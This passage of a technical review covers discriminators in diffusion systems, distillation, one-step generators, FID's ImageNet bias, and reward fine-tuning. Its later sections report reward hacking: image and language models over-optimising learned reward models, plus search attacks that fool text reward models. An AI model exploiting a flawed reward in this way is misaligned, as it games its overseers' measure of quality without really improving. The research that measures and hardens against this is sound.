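| Adversarial flow models | Stay close to the random input | No | Training diverges |
| CAT | Make intermediate outputs agree with the final one | Yes, with the generator | Training works, with a higher FID |

Adversarial flow models still depend on a learned judge, even though their second objective, the transport cost, has a fixed target. A diffusion model's target comes from real images, so a network can learn the data from it. The transport cost contains no information about real images and only selects one of many equally good solutions. All the information about real images still reaches the generator through the discriminator and, in the guided runs, the classifier. In the super-resolution GAN of Kuznedelev and colleagues,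 by contrast, the pixel error supplied the correct answer for every input. That GAN's stability is therefore much weaker evidence that adversarial training has been made stable.

The distinction affects how far the results might transfer. It should be possible to penalize the judge's slope wherever the judge's input can vary smoothly. A transport cost also needs a natural measure of distance between the generator's input and output. Such a measure exists for noise and images of the same size, but is harder to identify for a question and its answer.

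GAT and CAT also use a fixed target, in their case for the discriminator, which learns to reproduce DINOv2's features for real images. Those features don't change as the generator improves. GAT could still be trained without this target, but its images were considerably worse. A co-trained judge can thus learn some of its image features from a frozen network rather than from competing with the generator.

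Even a well-regularised judge can become less useful over a long run. Li and colleagues turned a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss. Quality improved quickly, then slowly deteriorated until they began redrawing a random part of the discriminator every few thousand steps. They think the two networks had adapted to each other's peculiarities. Lin and colleagues also improved stalled training by deliberately disrupting the judge, but they attribute the stalls to vanishing gradients.

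## Discriminators that remain inside diffusion systems

Diffusion models have no discriminator in their main training loss, but many systems built around them still use one elsewhere. A discriminator helps train the autoencoder that turns compressed codes back into pictures, and another often helps cut the number of sampling steps. In 2026, researchers also used one to improve finished models without reducing their sampling steps. Researchers usually add a discriminator because squared error is lowest for the average of several possible answers, and averaging sharp pictures produces a blurred one.

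### The autoencoder

Latent diffusion models denoise compressed codes, which takes much less computation than denoising pixels. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 values, into 4,096 values. The decoder has to produce 48 times as many values as it receives, so it must fill in fine detail that the code doesn't determine.

Suppose a code records that a piece of cloth has fine black and white stripes, but not where they start. Each pixel is then equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white). If the decoder outputs grey, 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 at every pixel. If it draws sharp stripes, they match the original half the time, for an error of 0, and are exactly reversed the other half, for an error of 1. The average error is 0.5, twice that of the grey patch. A discriminator scores the sharp stripes higher, because they look real even in the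 wrong place, while grey cloth is easy to tell from striped cloth.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2021) described the autoencoder VQGAN in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They trained its decoder with a reconstruction error, a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss. The perceptual loss compares the features that a frozen vision network computes for the original and the copy. The adversarial loss comes from a patch discriminator, which scores small regions separately, so its scores depend more on texture than on composition. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) kept this combination in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion.

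The size of a discriminator's gradient changes during training, so a fixed weight on the adversarial loss could be too strong at one point and too weak at another. VQGAN recalculates the weight as it trains:

λ = ‖gradient of the reconstruction loss‖ / (‖gradient of the adversarial loss‖ + δ)

Both gradients are with respect to the decoder's last layer, the reconstruction loss includes the perceptual loss, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the first gradient has length 2 and the second 0.5, λ is 4, which scales the second to the same length as the first. The rule limits the size of the judge's gradient but can't correct its direction if that is wrong. Esser and colleagues also recommend leaving out the adversarial loss for at least the first pass through the data.

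Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with adversarial flow models, where the size of the adversarial gradient varied with the architecture, the initialization and the strength of the gradient penalty. They could not find one weight for the transport cost that worked at every model size until they divided the gradient by a running average of its norm.

Audio systems are trained in much the same way. HiFi-GAN (2020), a vocoder that turns spectrograms into sound, is trained with both discriminators and a fixed measure of spectrogram error. EnCodec, Meta's 2022 audio codec, combines reconstruction and adversarial losses and rescales their gradients to keep them balanced.

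Many recent image models use an adversarially trained decoder but don't train against a discriminator themselves. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the autoencoder used by each ImageNet system it compares. The diffusion transformers DiT and SiT and most of the one-step models from 2025 and 2026 in its comparison use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The autoencoder's adversarial training ended before any of these models began training, so it can't destabilise them.

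Diffusion can also work without this decoder. JiT, a flow-matching model that works directly on pixels, has no autoencoder and therefore no discriminator. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, its largest version reached an FID of 1.82, against 2.06 for SiT, though it has about three times as many parameters. The adversarial decoder therefore seems to be an optional way to save computation.

### Fewer sampling steps

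Distillation trains a student network to do in one or a few steps what a trained diffusion model, its teacher, does in dozens. The obvious loss is the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's for the same starting noise. Lin and colleagues point out that a model with fewer steps has less capacity to reproduce the teacher's exact output, so losses that match point by point tend to leave some blur. They add that many of the best few-step models still rely on adversarial training "for final refinement". A discriminator only requires the student's pictures to look right as a set, so the student doesn't have to copy each of the teacher's pictures.

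*Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) describes two early examples. Adversarial diffusion distillation, the 2023 method behind the fast image model SDXL-Turbo, starts the generator from a diffusion model's weights and trains it against a discriminator that uses a pretrained image classifier. Its successor uses a pretrained diffusion model as the discriminator and works on compressed codes, which makes higher resolutions practical. In both methods, unlike in the GANs of 2018, the generator can already make good images and the discriminator can already recognise their contents when adversarial training begins.

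### Distribution matching and its hidden judge

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) seems at first to avoid the discriminator. It uses two denoisers. The teacher, which stays frozen, has learned to denoise real images. The second network, the critic, learns to denoise the student's images while the student trains. The program adds noise to an image from the student and asks both for their estimate of the clean image. If the student makes some kind of image too often, the critic's estimate leans towards that kind more than the teacher's does, and the difference gives the correction:

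push on the student's image ∝ teacher's estimate − critic's estimate

This rule is based on the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. A denoiser's estimate determines the score, and the difference between the student's and teacher's scores gives the slope of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, with noise added to both.

The earlier example with data at +1 and −1 illustrates the rule. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a noisy value of 0.5, the teacher's estimate is always 0.46, but the critic's correct estimate depends on the student.

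| Student's probability of +1 | Teacher's estimate | Up-to-date critic's estimate | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.83 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | −0.19 | +0.65 |

Suppose the student overshoots from 0.8 to 0.2 while the critic's estimate stays at 0.83. The push is then −0.37 when it should be +0.65, so the student moves further in the wrong direction. An outdated discriminator caused the same error in the original example.

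The critic is a co-trained judge, because the student's training signal passes through it and it keeps learning from the student's outputs. *Phased DMD* (2025) calls DMD an adversarial method analogous to GANs. But the critic's only task is to denoise the student's images accurately, so it doesn't work against the student. A more accurate critic makes the student's updates more correct, whereas a more accurate discriminator can leave a GAN's generator without a gradient. DMD therefore helps to separate the two suspected causes of trouble in GANs, the moving target and the opposed objectives. Instability in DMD would show that a moving target can cause instability even when the networks aren't directly opposed.

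The original version of DMD relied on a regression loss, which compared the student's image with a fixed target, the teacher's image for the same noise. This took a lot of computation because the teacher had to generate every target image in advance. For the text-to-image model SDXL, Yin and colleagues estimate that generating 12 million such images would take about 700 days on one A100 processor, more than four times the computation of their whole training run. When they simply removed the regression loss, training became unstable, and the average brightness of the student's images rose and fell periodically. They traced this to the critic, which could not keep up with the student, and gave it five updates for each update of the student.

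They called the improved method DMD2 and added an ordinary discriminator. One round of training for a one-step student goes as follows.

1. The student turns random noise into an image.
2. The program adds a random amount of noise to the image and passes it to the frozen teacher and the critic.
3. It subtracts the critic's estimate of the clean image from the teacher's and uses the chain rule to turn the difference into a change in the student's weights.
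4. A small classifier attached to the middle of the critic scores the noisy image as real or generated, and the student receives a second gradient from that score. On ImageNet, this adversarial loss has a weight of only 0.003.
5. The student's weights then stay fixed for five critic updates. In each one, the critic practises denoising images from the student, and the classifier practises telling noisy generated images from noisy real ones.

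The next table gives results for one-step generation on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training signal for the student | Judge updates per student update | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching and regression | 1 | 2.62 |
| Distribution matching | 1 | 3.48 |
| Distribution matching | 5 | 2.61 |
| Distribution matching and discriminator | 5 | 1.51 |
| Discriminator | 1 | 2.56 |
| Discriminator | 5 | 2.52 |

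Five critic updates per round kept training stable without the fixed target. Ten were also stable but much slower, and raising the critic's learning rate fivefold worked less well than five updates. The right number depends on the model, and distilling Stable Diffusion 1.5 took ten. Adding the discriminator improved results further, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its use of real images. A student that learns only from its teacher inherits the teacher's errors, but a discriminator trained on photographs can correct some of them. After longer training, the student reached an FID of 1.28 with one pass, slightly better than the teacher's best score of 1.36 with 511 passes.

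For SDXL, the two judges improved different things. A four-step student trained without the discriminator made oversaturated, overly smooth pictures. A student trained with the discriminator alone had the best FID, 13.77 against 19.32 for the full method, but its images followed the prompts less closely and looked worse, and Yin and colleagues report that training was hard to keep stable. The full method still lost some variety, as one would expect from this form of the divergence, which penalizes omissions only lightly. It scored 0.61 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.64 for the teacher.

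Later work supports the view that DMD and GANs are closely related. If p and q are an image's probabilities under the target and the student, the best discriminator's raw output is log p − log q, whose slope is the difference between the two scores in DMD. *DMAD* (2026) therefore replaces both score estimates with a single discriminator. By contrast, *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026) describes an ImageNet recipe with no regression or GAN loss and only one critic update per student update. Distillation can therefore work without a discriminator in the strict sense, though this recipe still depends on a judge trained alongside the student.

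The compute needed to keep that judge up to date remains a concern, especially for video. According to *SGMD* (2026), a method for distilling video models, DMD often needs several critic updates per round, and making fewer leads to lag, instability and less consistent samples.

### Adversarial post-training for video

Speed matters even more for video, because every sampling step processes many frames. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) further trained a pretrained diffusion model against a discriminator on real data. The resulting model generates two seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second in real time, with a single pass through the network.

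*SeedVR2* (2025) applies a similar two-stage method to restoring damaged or low-resolution video. The first stage distils the diffusion model into a one-step generator, without using a discriminator. The second trains that generator against a discriminator that starts from the pretrained diffusion network, with a few added layers that produce a score. The discriminator is trained with an approximate R1 penalty.

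A good generator and a pretrained judge did not guarantee stable training. Lin, Xia and colleagues added the penalty and also changed the architecture and training procedure to improve stability and quality.

### Refining a model that keeps its steps

A discriminator can also improve a diffusion model without making it faster. For their continuous adversarial flow models, Lin and colleagues had to design a discriminator that judges velocities. Ten epochs of this adversarial post-training more than halved SiT's FID when sampling without guidance, whereas ten more epochs of flow matching didn't lower it.

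Their discriminator assigns a number, D, to each point between noise and data. It scores a velocity by how fast D changes when a point moves at that velocity. The discriminator's loss pulls this rate towards 1 for real velocities and towards −1 for the generator's, while the generator's loss pulls the rate for its velocities towards 1. Because the rate is linear in the velocity, the average rate for the real velocities at a point equals the rate for their average. Once the generator predicts that average, the discriminator's loss is lowest when D is flat. The ideal prediction is therefore the same as in flow matching.

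The gain took even less generator training than the ten epochs suggest. Only the discriminator trained for the first two epochs, and it then received 16 updates for each generator update. Since Lin and colleagues count the images that both networks see, the generator had only about 2,400 updates, against roughly 50,000 in the comparison run. SiT's recall, which measures coverage, rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69.

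Much of the advantage disappears with classifier-free guidance, which most current systems use. At each step, guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without a class label or prompt. The table gives the best FID for each model.

| Model | Guidance | Before | After adversarial post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, compressed codes | None | 8.26 | 3.63 |
| SiT, compressed codes | Best setting | 2.06 | 1.53 |
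| JiT, pixels | None | 7.17 | 3.57 |
| JiT, pixels | Best setting | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Guidance and the discriminator seem to correct some of the same errors. With both in use, JiT's improvement is almost too small to matter.

The method also worked on Z-Image, a text-to-image model with six billion parameters. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions. With guidance, the model scored 0.85 on it after adversarial training and 0.81 after the same number of iterations of flow matching on the same data. On another test of how well images follow prompts, the scores were 85.2 and 83.7. The original Z-Image scored 86.4 on that test, so adversarial training recovered only part of what the model had lost in the move to new data.

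Lin and colleagues recommend first training without the discriminator, mainly because adversarial training takes more computation. It needs a second network, extra derivative calculations, and several discriminator updates for each generator update. A smaller model trained adversarially from scratch also learned more slowly than with flow matching, and they had to search for new settings as training went on.

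Adversarial training was still fragile even when it started from a good model that had already trained for 1,400 epochs. With 8 discriminator updates per generator update instead of 16, training diverged and the FID rose to 295. A learning rate five times higher had much the same effect, with an FID of 284.

### One-step generators without a discriminator

Several recent methods aim for one-step generation with no discriminator in the loss. MeanFlow (2025) predicts the average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to data, where flow matching predicts the velocity at a single point. If u is the average velocity between times s and t, a single jump of −(t − s)·u takes the image from time t back to time s. The training data don't contain the correct u. But (t − s)·u is the total movement over the stretch, and differentiating it with respect to t gives

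u = v − (t − s) · du/dt

where v is the velocity at time t, for which training has the same targets as flow matching. The network's own current predictions supply du/dt, so part of the target moves as the network learns, even though no judge is involved.

*SoFlow* (Luo, Yuan and Liu, 2025) avoids that derivative by training each long jump to agree with a jump to the same destination from a point slightly further along the path. Its largest model reached an FID of 2.96, compared with 3.43 for MeanFlow with the same architecture and number of epochs. The paper reports that changing targets made earlier one-step methods of this kind unstable, and that later work stabilized them by adding a flow-matching loss, which has a fixed target. SoFlow also includes this loss. A fixed target is useful for stabilizing training even when the changing target doesn't come from a judge.

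These methods use no frozen feature network in their losses, but their FIDs may overstate the quality of their images. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports an FID of 3.85 for an improved version of MeanFlow with one step, and 20.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 25 steps. Stable Diffusion did better on PickScore, which predicts human preferences, scoring 22.0 against 20.1. The FID comparison is unfair to Stable Diffusion, which generates from text prompts and wasn't trained specifically to imitate ImageNet. Still, the one-step images had visible distortions despite their low FID.

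Drifting Models replace the discriminator with a rule. For each generated image, the program calculates a pull towards similar real images and a push away from similar generated ones, then trains the generator to move its output accordingly. When the real and generated distributions match, the forces cancel. Deng and colleagues found that the pull and push had to be equally strong. In short runs, the FID was 8.46 with equal forces, 41 with the pull 50% stronger, and 177 with no push.

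The push does part of what a co-trained judge does, because it detects what the generator currently makes too often. The program computes it from each new batch of images, so no second network can fall behind the generator, but the method needs many images at once. The FID worsened from 8.46 to 20.43 when the number of real images per class in each batch was reduced from 64 to one.

Drifting Models rely on a frozen feature network to measure how similar images are, and Deng and colleagues could not make the method work on ImageNet without one. The results also depend heavily on the network's quality. A wider encoder with longer pretraining lowered the FID to 4.28, and a little extra training on image classification lowered it to 3.36. Some of that last gain may come from the metric, since FID uses features from a network that was also trained to classify photographs. For robot control, where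 the outputs have far fewer dimensions, the method worked without a feature network.

W-Flow (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*) keeps the attraction and repulsion but derives them from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. It matches a batch of generated images to a batch of real ones, and then to a second batch of generated ones. Each image in the first batch moves towards the average of its real matches and away from the average of its generated ones. In theory, this movement stops only when the generated and real distributions are the same, a guarantee that Drifting Models lack. W-Flow reuses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and the frozen encoder that Deng and colleagues trained.

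All the FIDs below are for one-step generation on ImageNet at 256 pixels, and none of the methods trains its generator against a discriminator.

| Method | Works on | Frozen feature network in the loss | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | Compressed codes | No | 3.43 |
| SoFlow | Compressed codes | No | 2.96 |
| Improved MeanFlow | Compressed codes | No | 1.72 |
| Drifting Models | Compressed codes | Yes | 1.54 |
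| Drifting Models | Pixels | Yes | 1.61 |
| W-Flow | Compressed codes | Yes | 1.29 |

W-Flow has a better FID than CAT, the one-step GAN that scored 1.56. The pixel version of Drifting Models avoids adversarial training more completely, with neither a discriminator in its loss nor an adversarially trained decoder, and it nearly matches CAT at 1.61. One-step generation therefore doesn't require a co-trained judge, at least on ImageNet. The generator's training signal does still pass through the feature network, which acts as a frozen judge. Deng and colleagues tested image generation only with ImageNet's class labels, so their results don't show whether the method could replace discriminators in text-to-image or video models.

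### When the discriminator enters training

Diffusion systems that use a discriminator usually add it late in training. In the longest ImageNet run of DMD2, the student trained for 400,000 updates without the adversarial loss, then 150,000 with it at a lower learning rate. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it trained for 40,000 updates without the loss and 5,000 with it. By the time the discriminator is added, the generated images are already close to real ones, so the adversarial loss can mainly improve texture and other fine detail.

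The adversarial loss is often paired with a second training signal that includes something fixed, such as the original image in an autoencoder or the frozen teacher in DMD2. Post-training with continuous adversarial flow models is an exception, because the adversarial loss is the generator's only loss. When Lin and colleagues added a small transport cost as a second objective, the FID without guidance worsened from 3.63 to 4.50. A good starting point therefore seems to be a more general condition than a fixed signal, which matters most when the generator still has a lot to learn.

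## What happens when the learned judge is frozen

Freezing the judge gives the generator a fixed target, but it also removes the correction that co-training provides. Any trained judge overrates some outputs, especially ones unlike its training data. The generator moves towards these outputs as readily as towards real improvements, and a frozen judge is never updated to lower their scores. Lin and colleagues describe this correction in their continuous adversarial flow models, where many different velocities can get the same score. The generator can drift among them until the discriminator's next updates counter the drift, and this slows convergence.

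A frozen discriminator fails quickly, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test, because it has learned only to separate real images from the generator's current ones. What classifiers and reward models learn depends less on the generator, so they stay useful for longer after freezing, and their failures are harder to notice.

### Guidance with and without a classifier

Classifier guidance, which helped diffusion models overtake GANs on ImageNet, uses a frozen judge during sampling. Write z for the noisy image, c for the desired class, σ for the amount of noise and ε(z, c) for the diffusion model's noise prediction. The sampler replaces that prediction with

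ε(z, c) − w · σ · ∇ log p(c | z)

where p(c | z) is the classifier's probability for the class, ∇ is the slope with respect to the image, and w sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so the extra term moves the image towards a higher class probability. The results come approximately from a distribution proportional to p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w.

Following a classifier's gradient is also the standard way to make an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022) therefore asked in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* whether guidance improved FID and the Inception Score, which both rely on a classifier, simply because it was adversarial. They also noted that stepping along a classifier's gradient resembles GAN training.

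Their alternative needs no classifier. They trained one diffusion model but hid the class label in a random 10 or 20% of training examples, so the model learned to predict noise with the label and without it. The sampler then uses

(1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Classifier-free guidance removes both the separate classifier and its gradient. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(z | c)/p(z) acts as an implicit classifier, and if the noise predictions were exact, the method would amount to guidance by that classifier. Real networks' predictions are inexact, and the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans therefore conclude that their method can't be a gradient attack on an image classifier.

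The table gives their results on ImageNet at 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

At its best setting, the method beat the FID of 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. (Each step takes two passes through the network. With half as many steps, and so comparable computation, the FID was 3.04.) Guidance can therefore produce these gains without fooling a classifier. Classifier guidance may still have been partly adversarial, since a classifier can predict the label without using most of the image, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

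Strong guidance reduces variety under either formula. Suppose a class contains two equally common kinds of picture, typical and unusual. The classifier recognises typical ones with probability 0.9 and unusual ones with probability 0.45. The factor p(c | z)^w makes typical pictures 2^w times as common as unusual ones, so they make up 67% of the output at w = 1 and 94% at w = 4. Ho and Salimans also saw saturated colours at w = 3, with no separate judge to exploit. Oversaturation is a common complaint about models trained on rewards, but by itself it is weak evidence of exploitation, since it can appear without a separate judge.

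### FID as a frozen judge

FID depends on a frozen network too. Researchers seldom train a generator on it directly, but they use it to choose architectures, settings and saved weights, which is a slower way of optimising against the same network.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) found that on face photographs, FID is most sensitive to regions outside the face, where the Inception network detects things such as seat belts and bow ties. The features that FID compares come from the layer just before the network's final classification, so they correspond closely to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't include faces.

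Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the FID of StyleGAN2 without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 images, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They then sampled 50,000 of the images, using the weights as probabilities. As a check, they computed the same distance with features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels.

| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change in CLIP-based distance |
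|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The resampled sets did not look clearly better, although a 60% improvement should be easy to see. Face images with large weights had visible flaws about as often as those with small weights. Some of the improvement may be real, but most of it came from matching how often ImageNet's classes seemed to appear.

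The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network pretrained to classify ImageNet. On faces, it matched StyleGAN2's FID and had similar recall, but its faces were much more distorted. StyleGAN2 did much better on the CLIP-based distance, in agreement with human raters. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the pretrained network leaked ImageNet features into the generator's training, making its FID better than the quality of its faces warranted. They suspect similar interference when ImageNet classifiers are used in sampling, as in classifier-guided diffusion.

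A small FID gap therefore can't establish whether GANs or diffusion models are better. On bedrooms, for example, diffusion's lead over StyleGAN was far smaller than the amount resampling alone changed FID on other photographs. The ImageNet results are probably safer, since those images show the classes the network was trained on, and Ho and Salimans set a record without a classifier. Recall has the same problem because it usually relies on ImageNet features too, but the flamingos missing from BigGAN-deep's output are visible without any metric. The same caution applies to small differences between recent one-step generators trained with help from frozen feature networks.

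Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for detecting failed runs and for comparing settings of the same model. They warn about using it to compare different architectures or training methods, as researchers did when they moved from GANs to diffusion.

### Fine-tuning diffusion models on rewards

Reward fine-tuning gives a frozen judge direct control over the generator's weights. Developers do it in two ways.

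The more direct way is to backpropagate through the reward. The program generates an image, scores it with the reward model, and uses the chain rule to work back through the image and the denoising steps and compute how the generator's weights affect the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, showed that this works through the whole sampling procedure but is more efficient through only the last few steps. The method trains quickly but can need a lot of memory (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, 2024). It also needs a reward that changes smoothly with the image, so a program that counts objects can't serve as the reward.

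Policy gradients need only the score. The program generates a group of images x for one prompt, computes each reward r(x), and moves the weights in the direction

average of (r(x) − b) · ∇ log p(x)

where b is typically the group's average reward and ∇ is now the slope with respect to the weights. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then b is 0.5. The update makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely. A diffusion model can't easily compute p(x), so some methods treat each noisy denoising step as a separate choice with a known probability. Others use the flow-matching loss on the generated image as a stand-in for −log p(x).

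According to *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), both approaches are highly prone to over-optimisation. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured one form of it in policy-gradient methods. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval, the automatic test of objects, colours and positions, as the reward. For each prompt they generated 64 images and measured how different the images looked from one another, on a scale where 0 means they look the same. Because the damage grows with training, they compared most methods at a GenEval score of 0.95.

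| Training | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.155 |
| AWM | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| RAM, penalty weight 2 | 0.95 | 0.170 |
| RAM, penalty weight 3 | 0.95 | 0.184 |
| RAM (weight 2) with a distribution reward | 0.95 | 0.200 |

Flow-GRPO works through the denoising steps, while AWM and RAM use the flow-matching loss. All three lost at least a third of the original variety. The reward couldn't reflect this drop because it scores each image alone, so sixty-four near-copies of one correct picture would all get full marks. ImageReward and PickScore, two popular models of human preference, also score each image alone, which is why Passaro and colleagues didn't use them to detect reward hacking.

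The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which charges the new model for moving away from the original. In flow models it takes the form of a squared difference between the two models' predicted velocities. A heavier penalty on RAM preserved slightly more variety, but at a weight of 4 the model no longer reached 0.95. Passaro and colleagues therefore added a second reward for each image:

average distance to the model's own images − average distance to the original model's images

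The first term pushes the model's images apart, and the second pulls them towards what the original model would have made. As in Drifting Models, the program recalculates both from each new group of images. The added reward improved diversity at the same GenEval score, but only to two-thirds of the original level.

These figures measure lost variety. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of individual pictures in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, against several rewards. Training on HPS, a model of human preference, made the colours more striking but the objects less accurate, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector improved the objects but made the pictures look worse. Every reward they tried, including a combination of the two, left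 distortions such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

Hong and colleagues traced the distortions to errors in the judges. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. They then used about 200 labelled images from generators to refine the instructions of a vision-language model, in effect updating the judge once, by hand, on the kind of output it had been getting wrong. The refined model reached 80%. Adding its score to HPS raised a measure of realism from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

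### Over-optimisation curves for language models

Researchers had often seen language models exploit reward models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They attribute the problem to optimising against "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models".

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher in each pair counted as the preferred one. They trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's responses had really improved.

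They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. For both, they measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

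Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and reaches zero at d = 4. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so someone who sees only that score can't tell that the gain is shrinking. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000.

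Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner, but the test included only two sizes. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

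Two kinds of error produce the curves, and the simpler is noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 above average on gold. Such noise makes the gain smaller than it looks but never reverses it. The second kind of error occurs on responses unlike the proxy's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to this. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

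Collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation should reduce the second kind of error. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal stages with a fresh proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning curve implies an extra gain of β · d · log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to d. Retraining does not affect the errors captured by α, including noise.

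The same reinforcement-learning curve fits methods that train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

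√(min(log M, K))

The theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many random options using limited information. The highest of n independent Gaussian scores grows like √(2 log n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, therefore raises the limit on achievable gain by only about 41%. The KL budget should grow no faster than log M, because moving further adds risk without raising that limit.

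To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish between the two, but the results for the larger proxies fit the square root better. All these tests select or reweight responses that an unchanged model has already written. Reinforcement learning can move a model towards responses it would almost never have written before, and a proxy's errors may be worse on those.

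### Hardening a reward model before freezing it

Developers can also try to find a judge's errors before the generator exploits them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on text they had damaged by misspelling, repeating or removing words, substituting words chosen with the model's own gradient, and adding irrelevant sentences. Training penalised the reward model whenever damage raised a response's score. They also trained it to withstand small changes to its internal representation of the words.

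They then attacked the reward models. For 100 prompts, they used a search program to edit poor responses for up to 512 steps, trying to make them outscore a good one. In a separate test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into good responses and counted how often the score rose.

| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after hardening | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93% | 63% | 98, 276 |
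| Replacements guided by the gradient | 95% | 65% | 94, 272 |
| Plausible replacements from a language model | 99% | 97% | 49, 83 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 2.3% | 0.03% | – |

Accuracy on ordinary preference tests fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The training protected least against plausible replacements from a language model, the only attack in the table it had left out. These attacks took more steps than before but nearly always succeeded. A hardened judge is still frozen, so a generator that finds a weakness the training didn't cover can keep exploiting it.

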